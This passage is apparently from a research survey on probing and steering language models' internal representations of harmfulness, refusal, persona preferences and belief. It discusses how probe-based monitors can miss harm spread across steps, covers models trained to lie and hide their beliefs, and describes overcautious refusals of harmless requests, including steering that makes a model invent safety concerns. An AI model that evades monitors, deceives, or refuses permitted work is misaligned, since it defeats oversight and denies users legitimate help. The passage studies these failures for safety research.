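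A model's answer to a direct question can differ from what its hidden states encode and from how it writes. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* asked models questions such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" and found no sign that their answers drew on the knowledge that determines the probabilities they assign to strings. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this conclusion rests on null results. If the conclusion is right, models that answer such questions accurately do so with knowledge that they don't use for writing. A grammar probe could then agree with a model's answers and disagree with its writing, or the reverse.

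### Recognising harm and refusing to help

No measure of a model's moral conduct is as complete as string probability, but refusals are easy to count. Instruction-tuned models learn to refuse harmful requests, and researchers had already found a *refusal direction* that makes a model refuse when added to its hidden state. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used instruction-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models to test the common assumption that this direction also represents harmfulness.

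Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe fitted on ordinary cases could be tracking either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They measured whether the hidden states for these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for accepted harmless ones.

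They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds markers after the user's words. The table shows which ordinary cases the exceptions resembled.

| Exception | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
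| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the hidden states at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the chat-template markers that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The markers add no information about the request, so the model must be using those tokens to prepare its reply. When the researchers tried neighbouring tokens, only the last token of the request sorted both the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused by harmfulness in every model, so a probe one token away could give a different result.

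*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The model might refuse a harmless request because, by that point, it has misclassified the request as harmful. Both tokens would then represent harmfulness, the later one less accurately. Ruling out this explanation requires an intervention.

### A changed judgment or a changed answer

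Zhao and colleagues computed a *harmfulness direction* from the difference between a model's activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. In Llama 2 its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the two directions do different things.

Zhao and colleagues needed a question that a model would answer with an agreeable-sounding word if it detected harm. They described what the user wanted, then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model was to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. They illustrate the outcome with two requests.

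| What the user wants | Answer without steering | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary request makes the model respond with words of refusal, while adding it to the question about the cake makes the model answer "Certainly". This is a demanding test to pass, because a direction that made the model represent the cake as dangerous would produce both responses, but one that only made certain words more likely would not.

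The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake example, where the model answered "No" even without it. Adding the direction made the model answer that a bomb could not cause harm, which is the opposite of what a stronger perception of harm should do. The direction seems to promote words used in refusals, including "No".

A reader raised a related objection in the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. Answering "No" is not a real refusal, the reader argued, because a real refusal would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that they named the "refusal direction" for its function, and that it may produce refusal words without any broader concept of declining. One could test this by replacing "Certainly" and "No" with neutral answers such as "red" and "blue". If the refusal direction then stopped affecting the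 answers, it would contain little or no judgment of harm.

Even the harmfulness direction may not represent disapproval. Whether a request could cause harm is largely a factual question, and someone who enjoys causing harm could answer it correctly. Zhao and colleagues call the reading a "belief" about harmfulness, which fits better than "value".

The separation also appears in other models. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal in five families of instruction-tuned models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28, so a probe from the middle of the network would not fully separate them. Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, so the harmfulness direction may partly measure differences in style between the collections.

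### Refusing a request that the model rates harmless

Refusals of harmless requests are the clearest mismatch between a model's judgment and its conduct. A cautious model might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" because it contains a violent word, although the question is about stopping a computer program. Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden state at the end of such a request typically resembles those for harmless requests, and that the refusal appears only afterwards. Someone who inferred the model's judgment from its conduct would conclude that it had misunderstood the question.

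Refusals of harmless requests also seem to work differently from refusals of harmful ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests across many tasks, while refusals of harmless requests vary with the task and need more than one direction. They also found that the two kinds become distinguishable in the early layers. The unnecessary refusals may therefore not all come from one late decision to refuse, which complicates the account by Zhao and colleagues.

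Whether a model complies is also only a coarse measure of how it behaves. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. A model that recognises danger in these conversations should engage carefully, and a flat refusal may be a poor response. The paper criticises earlier work on refusal directions for usually recording whether a model complies and not how good its reply is. A harmfulness reading could be correct in such a conversation even if the model was wrong to refuse.

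Training can change a model's behavior much more than it changes this reading. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal changed little. Sturgeon and colleagues saw the same pattern for facts when they lightly trained a model to play historical characters. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal classified requests about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model used to detect unsafe content.

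One explanation is that models learn what people consider harmful mainly from text, and later training mostly changes how they use this knowledge. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility but do not settle it, because they studied instruction-tuned models and not the base versions.

### Labels from the model's own choices

Most moral probes use labels from people, or from another model standing in for people, so showing that the model acts on what the probes detect takes separate evidence. A probe that matches labels from the model's own behaviour does predict that behaviour, but the model may behave that way for reasons unrelated to morality. The same contrast exists for grammar, between grammaticality and string probability, and Wang and colleagues could read both from the same hidden state.

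In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used the models' own choices as labels. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had each model pick one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set two values against each other. They randomised the order of each pair so that a tendency to pick the first task would not favour any particular task.

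They then converted the choices into a *utility* for each task, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the utilities of the two tasks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between them into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. Suppose a model picks a maths problem over a poem 84% of the time, and the poem over helping with a scam 69% of the time. Utilities of 1.5 for the maths problem, 0.5 for the poem and 0 for the scam fit these figures, and they predict that the model will pick the maths problem over the scam 93% of the time. With thousands of tasks, no set of utilities fits every choice exactly, so the researchers used the set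 that made the observed choices most likely.

The last step was a linear probe that predicts a task's utility from a hidden state:

predicted utility = w · x + b

The hidden state x is taken from a prompt that contains only one task, usually at the marker that ends the user's turn. The probe therefore has to predict how a task would fare in a choice between tasks when the model has read only that one. Gilg and colleagues call the weights w the *preference vector*.

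On tasks not used for fitting, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the probe was fitted without a whole topic, such as coding, and then tested on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

### Liking a task or recognising its type

A probe could predict a model's choices without representing preference. For example, if a model tends to pick maths problems, a probe that detects maths will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues distinguish between describing ice cream as cold and evaluating it as good, and they wanted evidence of evaluation.

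The probe's success on new topics suggests that it detects more than topic, since a detector for maths should be of little use for ranking stories. A probe fitted on the output of a text encoder, a kind of embedding model, also predicted the utilities less well. But information about what the text describes does account for a good deal of the probe's success. According to the earlier report, hidden states from the base version of Gemma predicted the instruction-tuned version's preferences with a correlation of 0.63, even though the base model's own choices played no part in those labels. The base model's probe fell furthest behind on harmful requests and other sensitive topics, along with maths and coding, all of which developers emphasise in later training.

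Changing the preference while keeping the task constant gives better evidence. When Gilg and colleagues told a model that it adores or hates cheese, its choices changed, and so did the probe's scores for tasks about cheese. The two changes correlated at about 0.95. They then used maths problems about cheese and told the model to love either maths or cheese and find the other tedious. The probe's scores still followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

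In the most fine-grained test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model was playing. For example, one version might say that the character was fascinated by TED talks on AI, and the other that the character found them painfully dull. They then compared the scores of 50 tasks under the two versions. In 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma, the task that matched the edited sentence was the one whose score rose the most.

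### A persona that prefers harm

The hardest case was Damien Kross, a persona whose prompt describes a man who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless requests on the same topics. They supplied a reply that complied with each request and read the probe at the end of the reply. The table gives Gemma's average probe score for the harmful versions minus its average for the harmless ones.

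| Source of the score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored harmful exchanges above harmless ones. When the encoder processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt, its difference between harmful and harmless exchanges shrank but did not change sign. A prompt for another persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, also narrowed the gap in the preference vector's scores without reversing it. So neither the wording of the conversation nor the presence of a persona prompt seems enough to explain the reversal.

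However, the sign reversed clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the request, and at both points in Qwen, the gap moved towards zero but did not cross it. The encoder also responds to instructions, since its preference for true statements over false ones reversed when the prompt told the model to lie.

A second experiment tested the default assistant's probe on the evil persona's own choices. The two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.146, so a probe that captured only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil persona's slightly worse than chance. Instead, the probe, applied to hidden states from the evil persona, had a correlation of +0.243 with that persona's utilities, though this accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Across all 42 ways of fitting a probe on one of seven personas and testing it on another, the probe did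 better than the similarity between their preferences would predict.

The personas thus share some, but not all, of the machinery for preference. Fitting a probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. Training a persona into the model's weights gave mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe beat the corresponding baseline for all eleven characters tested. In Qwen, transfer between the assistant and a trained sadist persona was close to zero in both directions. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have the capacity to keep its personas' preferences more separate.

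### Changing what the model chooses

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the hidden states for the text of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical size of a hidden state, the chance that Gemma picked the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The vector's effect was almost as large when the model played other personas, with the chance rising from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

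The researchers chose the range of steering strengths for these figures after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that decision. A more serious limitation is that steering barely worked in Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences even more accurately than Gemma's, yet the effect of steering on choices in a small pilot was about a fifteenth as large. The probes that Xun tested also predicted a property well without giving much control over it.

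Gemma does not depend on the preference vector either. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the hidden states, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of cases. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The information the model uses to choose is probably spread over many directions, so pushing along one of them can determine the choice even though removing it has almost no effect.

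Activation patching suggests when the model makes its choice. The researchers ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the hidden states at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other, which switched the model's choice in 57% of cases. Patching a single layer worked best at layers 28 to 34, whereas steering the tasks themselves worked best at layers 17 to 26. The model may first encode how attractive each task is and then encode its decision at the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues found information about refusal in much the same part of the prompt, between the request and the reply.

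### Evaluation or obedience

Gilg and colleagues believe that the preference vector represents how favourable a task is to whichever persona is active. A sceptic could say it measures how well a task fits the prompt. The prompt for the evil persona, Damien Kross, tells the model to prefer harm, so harmful tasks fit it. On this view, the reversal under Damien Kross shows only that the model understood its instructions.

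Their best reply comes from steering. Adding the vector to the harmless task's text made the evil persona choose that task, against its instructions. If the vector increased compliance with the persona prompt, adding it anywhere should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task. Steering also worked when the persona prompt was in an earlier turn of the conversation.

Other evidence comes from cases where the prompt doesn't determine the model's choice. A prompt to love maths and hate cheese doesn't settle how to treat a maths problem about cheese, yet the probe followed the model's choices. The researchers also used no persona prompt for the characters trained into Llama, or for the default assistant when they fitted the original probe. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out.

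That last possibility deserves more weight than they give it. Adding the vector to a task might mark it as the one to do, much as underlining an item on a list would, without making it seem any better. Such a signal would explain why steering works under every persona, and would also track the choices in the cheese experiments.

Some results are hard to explain that way. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business documents, some of which concealed an ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. In other versions, a routine detail replaced the problem. Without steering, the model never reported an ethical problem in these versions. Subtracting the vector from the routine detail made it report one 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the vector was subtracted from an equally long neutral passage elsewhere. The documents contained no competing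 tasks for the vector to mark, so it seems to affect whether the model treats something as bad. However, the evidence is limited because the experiment used only nine scenarios.

The vector also separates true statements from false ones, and in Gemma that difference reversed when the persona was a compulsive liar. This resembles both the valence–assent axis that Lu and colleagues described and the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues saw on opposite day. These signals could all reflect either what the current character approves of or what is suitable to say or do next, which will rarely differ for a model that acts only by producing text.

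### No preference common to all personas

Some writers picture a language model as a single agent playing many personas. If that were right, and the agent had preferences of its own, those preferences might show through every persona. A probe fitted on the mathematician persona and tested on the slacker persona should then make errors biased towards the agent's preferences.

Gilg and colleagues looked for a lean toward the default assistant's preferences in their probes and did not find one. After they controlled for the preferences of the persona being tested, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was fitted on and at 0.29 with the default assistant's. When they controlled for both personas' preferences, what remained of the predictions resembled the preferences of several other personas about equally, with the mathematician's closest and the assistant's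 second.

This counts against the idea that every character is the assistant underneath. It is weaker evidence against a hidden agent of some other kind, because the researchers could compare the errors only with the seven sets of preferences they had measured. In the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, an assistant's preferences affected what a model wrote as the user, which suggested a default that extends beyond one character. But that experiment used a different model and measured output, so the two results do not directly conflict.

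### What the two directions track

The harmfulness direction and the preference vector can both make a model refuse. Subtracting the preference vector while Gemma answered ordinary requests made it refuse some of them and invent safety concerns. This shared effect doesn't make them equivalent, because the harmfulness direction comes from a distinction people drew between requests, while the preference vector comes from the choices a model made when it had to choose.

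The default assistant's least favourite tasks were harmful requests, so for it the two directions should mostly agree. But the mathematician's least favourite tasks included a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends, and the slacker liked being asked whether sharks are mammals. Neither preference has anything to do with harm. A low score on the preference vector may mean that a task is wrong, boring or difficult, depending on which persona is choosing.

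The preference vector is closer to the model's behavior than the harmfulness direction is, since a model can represent a request as harmful and still help with it. But the preference vector concerns choices between two unrelated tasks, which users seldom ask a model to make, and Gilg and colleagues cite a warning that the format of such questions strongly affects which preferences a model displays. The harmfulness direction may be more stable because it is further from behavior. Zhao and colleagues found that it survived training that changed what the model would do, whereas one sentence of a biography changed the preference scores.

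Measuring both directions on the same requests under the evil persona would test whether the harmfulness direction also depends on the persona. The preference vector should favour the harmful requests, at least in Gemma. If the harmfulness reading stayed high, the model would be representing both that the act does harm and that the character wants to do it. If it fell, the reading would depend on the character too, as the readings from Kozlowski and colleagues' fixed moral probes did on disputed political questions.

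## What a value probe can show

A researcher who fits a probe to separate honest acts from dishonest ones may report that the model "values honesty". This claim could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **The model can tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct.** The probe has to work on new acts and beat classifiers that have only the text to go on. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about authorship, uses four simple comparisons: short strings of characters, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and the average of the token vectors before the first layer. A moral probe that does no better than these has probably found vocabulary.
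2. **The model uses this information when it judges.** Changing the information inside the model has to change the verdict, and not just the word or letter that expresses it.
3. **The information is the current speaker's verdict.** The reading has to follow speakers whose opinions are unusual, while the model's own role stays the same.
4. **The model is disposed to act on it.** The reading has to predict what the model chooses, writes or refuses in new situations, and changing it has to change those actions.

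Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. A con artist, for example, knows what other people consider wrong and uses that knowledge to avoid suspicion. The last two claims are equivalent only in a base model.

### Why high accuracy does not reveal whose verdict a probe reads

Suppose that the author's judgment and the model's policy agree on a fraction q of the test items. A probe that tracks the author perfectly matches the policy wherever the two agree and nowhere else, so

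accuracy against the policy = q

With 1,000 items and q = 0.98, this probe scores 98% as a detector of the model's policy even though it tracks something else, because the two differ on only 20 items.

Real probes make errors. If a probe matches the author with accuracy a, and its errors are equally common on both kinds of item, then

accuracy against the policy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

The probe's accuracy against the author exceeds its accuracy against the policy by (2a − 1)(1 − q), where a is its accuracy against the author and q is the fraction of items on which the author and the policy agree. For a = 0.95 and q = 0.98, the probe scores 95% against the author and 93.2% against the policy. This 1.8-point gap is easy to overlook, and wrong labels on 2% of the items would affect as many items as the disagreement does.

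Looking at the 20 items separately helps if the probe matches the same candidate, either the author or the policy, on almost all of them. If it matches the author on 12 and the policy on eight, the true rate of agreement with the author could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

A better test uses items on which the author's and the policy's labels agree half the time (q = 0.5). The same probe would then score 95% against the author and 50% against the policy. From a pool of 10,000 items with q = 0.98, a researcher could take all 200 disagreements and add 200 agreements. But selecting for disagreement also selects for mislabelled items. If 1% of the policy labels are wrong, 98 of the 9,800 agreements will look like disagreements and make up a third of all apparent disagreements. The researcher should therefore measure the model's behaviour on the selected items again.

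Common opinion is a third candidate. Each item has only two possible verdicts, so at least two of the three candidates will match on it. A good test therefore needs several kinds of item.

| Item | Common opinion | Author | Model's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler boasts of selling fake heart pills | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, and an overcautious model refuses | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
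| A columnist condemns a practice that most people accept, and the model condemns it too | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Each kind of item also needs a counterpart with the verdict reversed, so that a probe cannot pass by always giving the same answer. The choice of items changed the result for Kozlowski and colleagues, whose moral probes looked stable across political personas until they tested disputed actions.

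### Whether steering changes the judgment or the answer

Steering has a similar problem, because it may change the model's verdict or only the symbol that expresses it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing the answer key. It uses NormBank, a collection of situations in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

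In the original prompts, answer A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". Gao and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions just before the answer in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected", a direction that represents being expected should favour A, while one that represents the letter C should still favour C.

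The table shows how much further steering moved the log odds towards the original letter and towards the original meaning than random directions did, averaged over the models.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Towards the original letter | Towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
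| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Steering appears very successful under the original key, where a shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100. Under every other key, it mainly favoured the letters from the original key, and under two keys it worked against the intended meaning. The order of the options could not explain this. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, following the meaning more than the symbol in a larger test that also varied the symbols and their order.

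On average, a small component of each direction, with 15.4% of its squared length, produced 96.3% of the pull towards the old letters, and the rest produced 1%. Directions that Gao and colleagues computed at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, had almost no such pull, but they also did little to move the model towards the intended meaning.

The result was better on Social Chemistry 101, the test closest to moral judgment, where models label actions as bad, ok or good. Averaged over the models, steering followed the meaning more than the letter under all five new keys. The better result may have little to do with morality, because Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers in this test. In NormBank, too, the letters had a weak effect halfway through the network and a stronger one later.

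This affects some of the evidence on moral steering more than the rest. Hu, Zeng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues computed their directions from plain descriptions of conduct, so they cannot encode an option letter. Shi's result is more open to this problem, because the prompts asked whether an action was acceptable and the measure was the odds of the word "acceptable". One could check for this by repeating the experiment with "blue" for acceptable and "red" for unacceptable, then swapping the colours.

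A direction that passes this test may still not change what a model writes in free text. Gao and colleagues tried published directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in two Llama 2 models. The refusal direction strongly shifted multiple-choice answers toward refusal but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy direction had no such effect on multiple-choice answers, but it made the free text more sycophantic.

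### Side effects of steering

Steering can also have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, make up fewer facts or show less bias, and measured the effects on other behaviours.

- Suppressing refusal lowered scores on a test of commonsense morality by up to 26%. The damage was severe in Llama-3.1-8B and negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B.
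- Steering against made-up facts shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.
- Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily, worsened by up to 76%.
- Average changes in reasoning scores stayed below 2%.

Applying the direction only to prompts that resembled the target cases usually reduced the side effects but did not remove them. Siu and colleagues did not steer moral judgment, so steering it could have different side effects.

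Reasoning stays stable under steering, so control tasks may miss other side effects. Yu and colleagues checked that moral steering hardly affected a test of general knowledge, and Cho and colleagues checked ratings such as the sizes of animals. If steering disturbs such abilities least, a direction can pass these checks while also changing the political views the model expresses or how readily it flatters users. Better controls would include other social and evaluative judgments.

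### A design that separates the explanations

A single experiment could test all four claims. It might start with 100 pairs of acts, one acceptable and one unacceptable, such as returning a lost wallet and keeping it. Each act is described once in correct English and once with errors, and each description appears in two diaries, one by someone who approves of the act and one by someone who condemns it. This gives 100 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 800 items. The diarist disagrees with common opinion on half of them, so q = 0.5 for those two candidates.

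| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Cross moral quality with grammaticality | The probe reads how well-formed or natural a sentence is |
| Add rude guests, forgotten tents and lost raffles | The probe reads valence, or the breach of any norm |
| Leave out "morally" and balance words such as "cruel" | The probe detects a cue word |
| Vary the diarist while the model remains the assistant | The probe reads common opinion, or the model's role |
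| Fit a second probe on the model's own choices | The first probe predicts conduct only because the two sets of labels usually agree |
| Intervene on both directions, with new answer keys and random directions for comparison | The model holds the information without using it, or steering only favours certain words |

The researchers should fit the probes on some acts and test them on others, because eight versions of one act are not independent evidence. They should read the hidden state both at the end of the diary entry and just before the reply, since the verdict may change between those points.

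For the second probe, researchers would record which requests the model accepts and which of two tasks it picks. They would have to do this with the model in the role it will play, because Gilg and colleagues' probes were biased towards the preferences of the persona they were fitted on.

Suppose the first probe tracks the diarist's judgment and the second does not. Suppose also that steering along the first probe's direction changes how the model describes the diarist's attitude, but not whether the model will help someone keep a stranger's wallet. That direction would then represent the diarist's judgment without controlling the model's own behavior. If steering also changed the model's willingness to help, the model's representation of the diarist's judgment and its own disposition would share at least part of a mechanism.

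Comparing two versions of a model, such as the original and one trained on a persona, requires another control. If researchers fit a new probe to the new version, a change in the scores could come from the model or from the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore tested both the original and the persona-trained model with both the original and the refitted truth probe, for 30 personas.

| Average truth score | Original probe | Refitted probe |
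|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Persona-trained model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Changing both the model and the probe lowered the average score by 0.715. On average, changing the model accounted for 0.320 of this drop and changing the probe for 0.395. Without the two combinations that changed only one of them, someone could have attributed the whole drop to the persona training.

### Objections to belief probes, applied to values

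Philosophers have raised a version of the agreement problem for probes meant to read a model's beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) fitted truth probes to a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using statements that were nearly all affirmative. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of new scientific statements, but only 37 to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had learned a property that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could have tracked and still passed the original test, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by person X".

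The corresponding test for a moral probe is whether it gives opposite scores to "It was wrong to keep the wallet" and "It was not wrong to keep the wallet", even though both contain "wrong".

Some researchers have tried to avoid labels altogether. A method called contrast-consistent search takes a yes-or-no question, attaches each answer in turn to make x⁺ and x⁻, and looks for a probe p that gives the two consistent probabilities. It minimises the sum of

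[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

over all questions. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this cannot single out what a model knows. Take any property h of the question that is either 1 or 0, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Both terms are then zero, whatever h stands for. The proof applies equally to "Was this acceptable?", where h could be the verdict of the majority, the author or the model.

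Farquhar and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They added a character's randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", to film reviews. Probes fitted without labels then accurately predicted Alice's opinion, but not whether the review was positive. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers, although they differed from the others only in their random starting point.

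Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation for their film-review result. The probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer. The diaries in the design above should therefore convey approval or condemnation without using words that reappear in the verdict.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards for calling an internal state a belief. It should be accurate on settled questions, coherent across negation and rephrasing, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. The last three apply to values with little change, but accuracy is harder to test. Testing it requires undisputed moral cases, on which the majority, most authors and a well-behaved model all agree. The cases that are easiest to label therefore reveal the least about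 whose judgment a probe detects.

There may also be no independent moral fact to check a verdict against. Levinstein and Herrmann include "We are morally responsible for our choices" among the statements that nobody can label with confidence. But the four claims about value probes do not depend on moral facts, as long as researchers say whose standard they mean. Surveys can establish common opinion, a diary can show its author's view, and experiments can measure what a model does. For manners, a survey may settle the question, because being appropriate means little more than being accepted by a group. None of these methods can validate a probe for the *correct* answer to a disputed moral question.

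It is harder to say what counts as a mistake when there is no fact to get wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. A model can be wrong about a diarist's verdict. But if the model's own values are just its dispositions to act, an internal state can be wrong about them only by failing to match what the model goes on to do. This is a reason to check a supposed value against the model's behavior rather than against human moral labels.

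It is also harder to test whether a model uses a representation of beliefs or values than one of grammar. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example that if the representation of "people" is changed from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Beliefs have no such fixed effect, because accurate beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar but lead them to say different things. Knowledge of right and wrong is similar, so an experiment that changes a model's moral verdicts doesn't establish what the model would use those verdicts for.

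*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested belief probes and other detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney checked the models' written reasoning for evidence of their hidden beliefs. Detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. A judge that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the check favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. Value probes need a comparable test on models trained to have a known disposition and to hide it.

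### What a monitor needs

A monitor meant to stop an AI agent before it does harm only needs to predict the agent's next action, not discover any lasting values. A probe that follows the active persona may suit this purpose well, because a model playing a swindler is likely to act on the swindler's attitude.

Some evidence supports this defence. Kozlowski and colleagues' readings mostly matched what the model said under each persona. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that probes at a single token before a reply carry information about the state the reply goes on to express. In 23 of 32 combinations of model and concept, the early score was more closely related to the same probe's score over the reply than to that of a probe for any other concept.

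Kozlowski and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They warn that a model in a sympathetic persona could represent something harmful as beneficial, and a monitor would then miss it. They are right about a monitor that sounds an alarm whenever a moral probe reads "unacceptable", because the probe would read "acceptable" for the swindler.

A monitor could avoid this by using two probes, one for whether an act does harm and one for whether the current persona approves of it. When the default assistant is asked to help poison someone, the harm score should be high and the approval score low, and the assistant will probably refuse. The monitor would raise an alarm when both scores are high. This requires a harm score that stays stable when the persona changes. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found is a candidate, but they did not test it under a malicious persona.

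Google already uses probes for a narrower kind of monitoring. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), it has deployed them to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The researchers tested their probes on requests related to cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly when moved from short texts to long ones, and making them reliable took both new designs and more varied training data. Combining the probes with a language model prompted to classify the text gave the best accuracy for little compute. Such a probe can be useful even if it doesn't measure what Gemini values.

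A probe that scores well can still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can reach an AUC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content, and that acting on a fairly accurate detector's output can make an agent less successful.

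A monitor also has to improve on evidence that is easier to get. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes that predict when a model will make something up. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output predicted these errors at least as well as the probe did. Steering along the probe's direction did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could give a warning before the model had written anything. A value probe could likewise be useful for monitoring without any causal role, if it gave an earlier or more reliable warning than reading the model's output.

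Even an accurate monitor may detect the wrong thing. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) objects that lie detectors equate deception with lying. In experiments with three open models, some reliably misled their audience without saying anything false, which a truth probe is not built to detect. A moral probe that scores one sentence at a time can similarly miss harm that is spread across several steps. For example, an agent could look up an elderly man's address, learn when his daughter is away and write him a friendly letter, and no step would look wrong until the letter asked for money.
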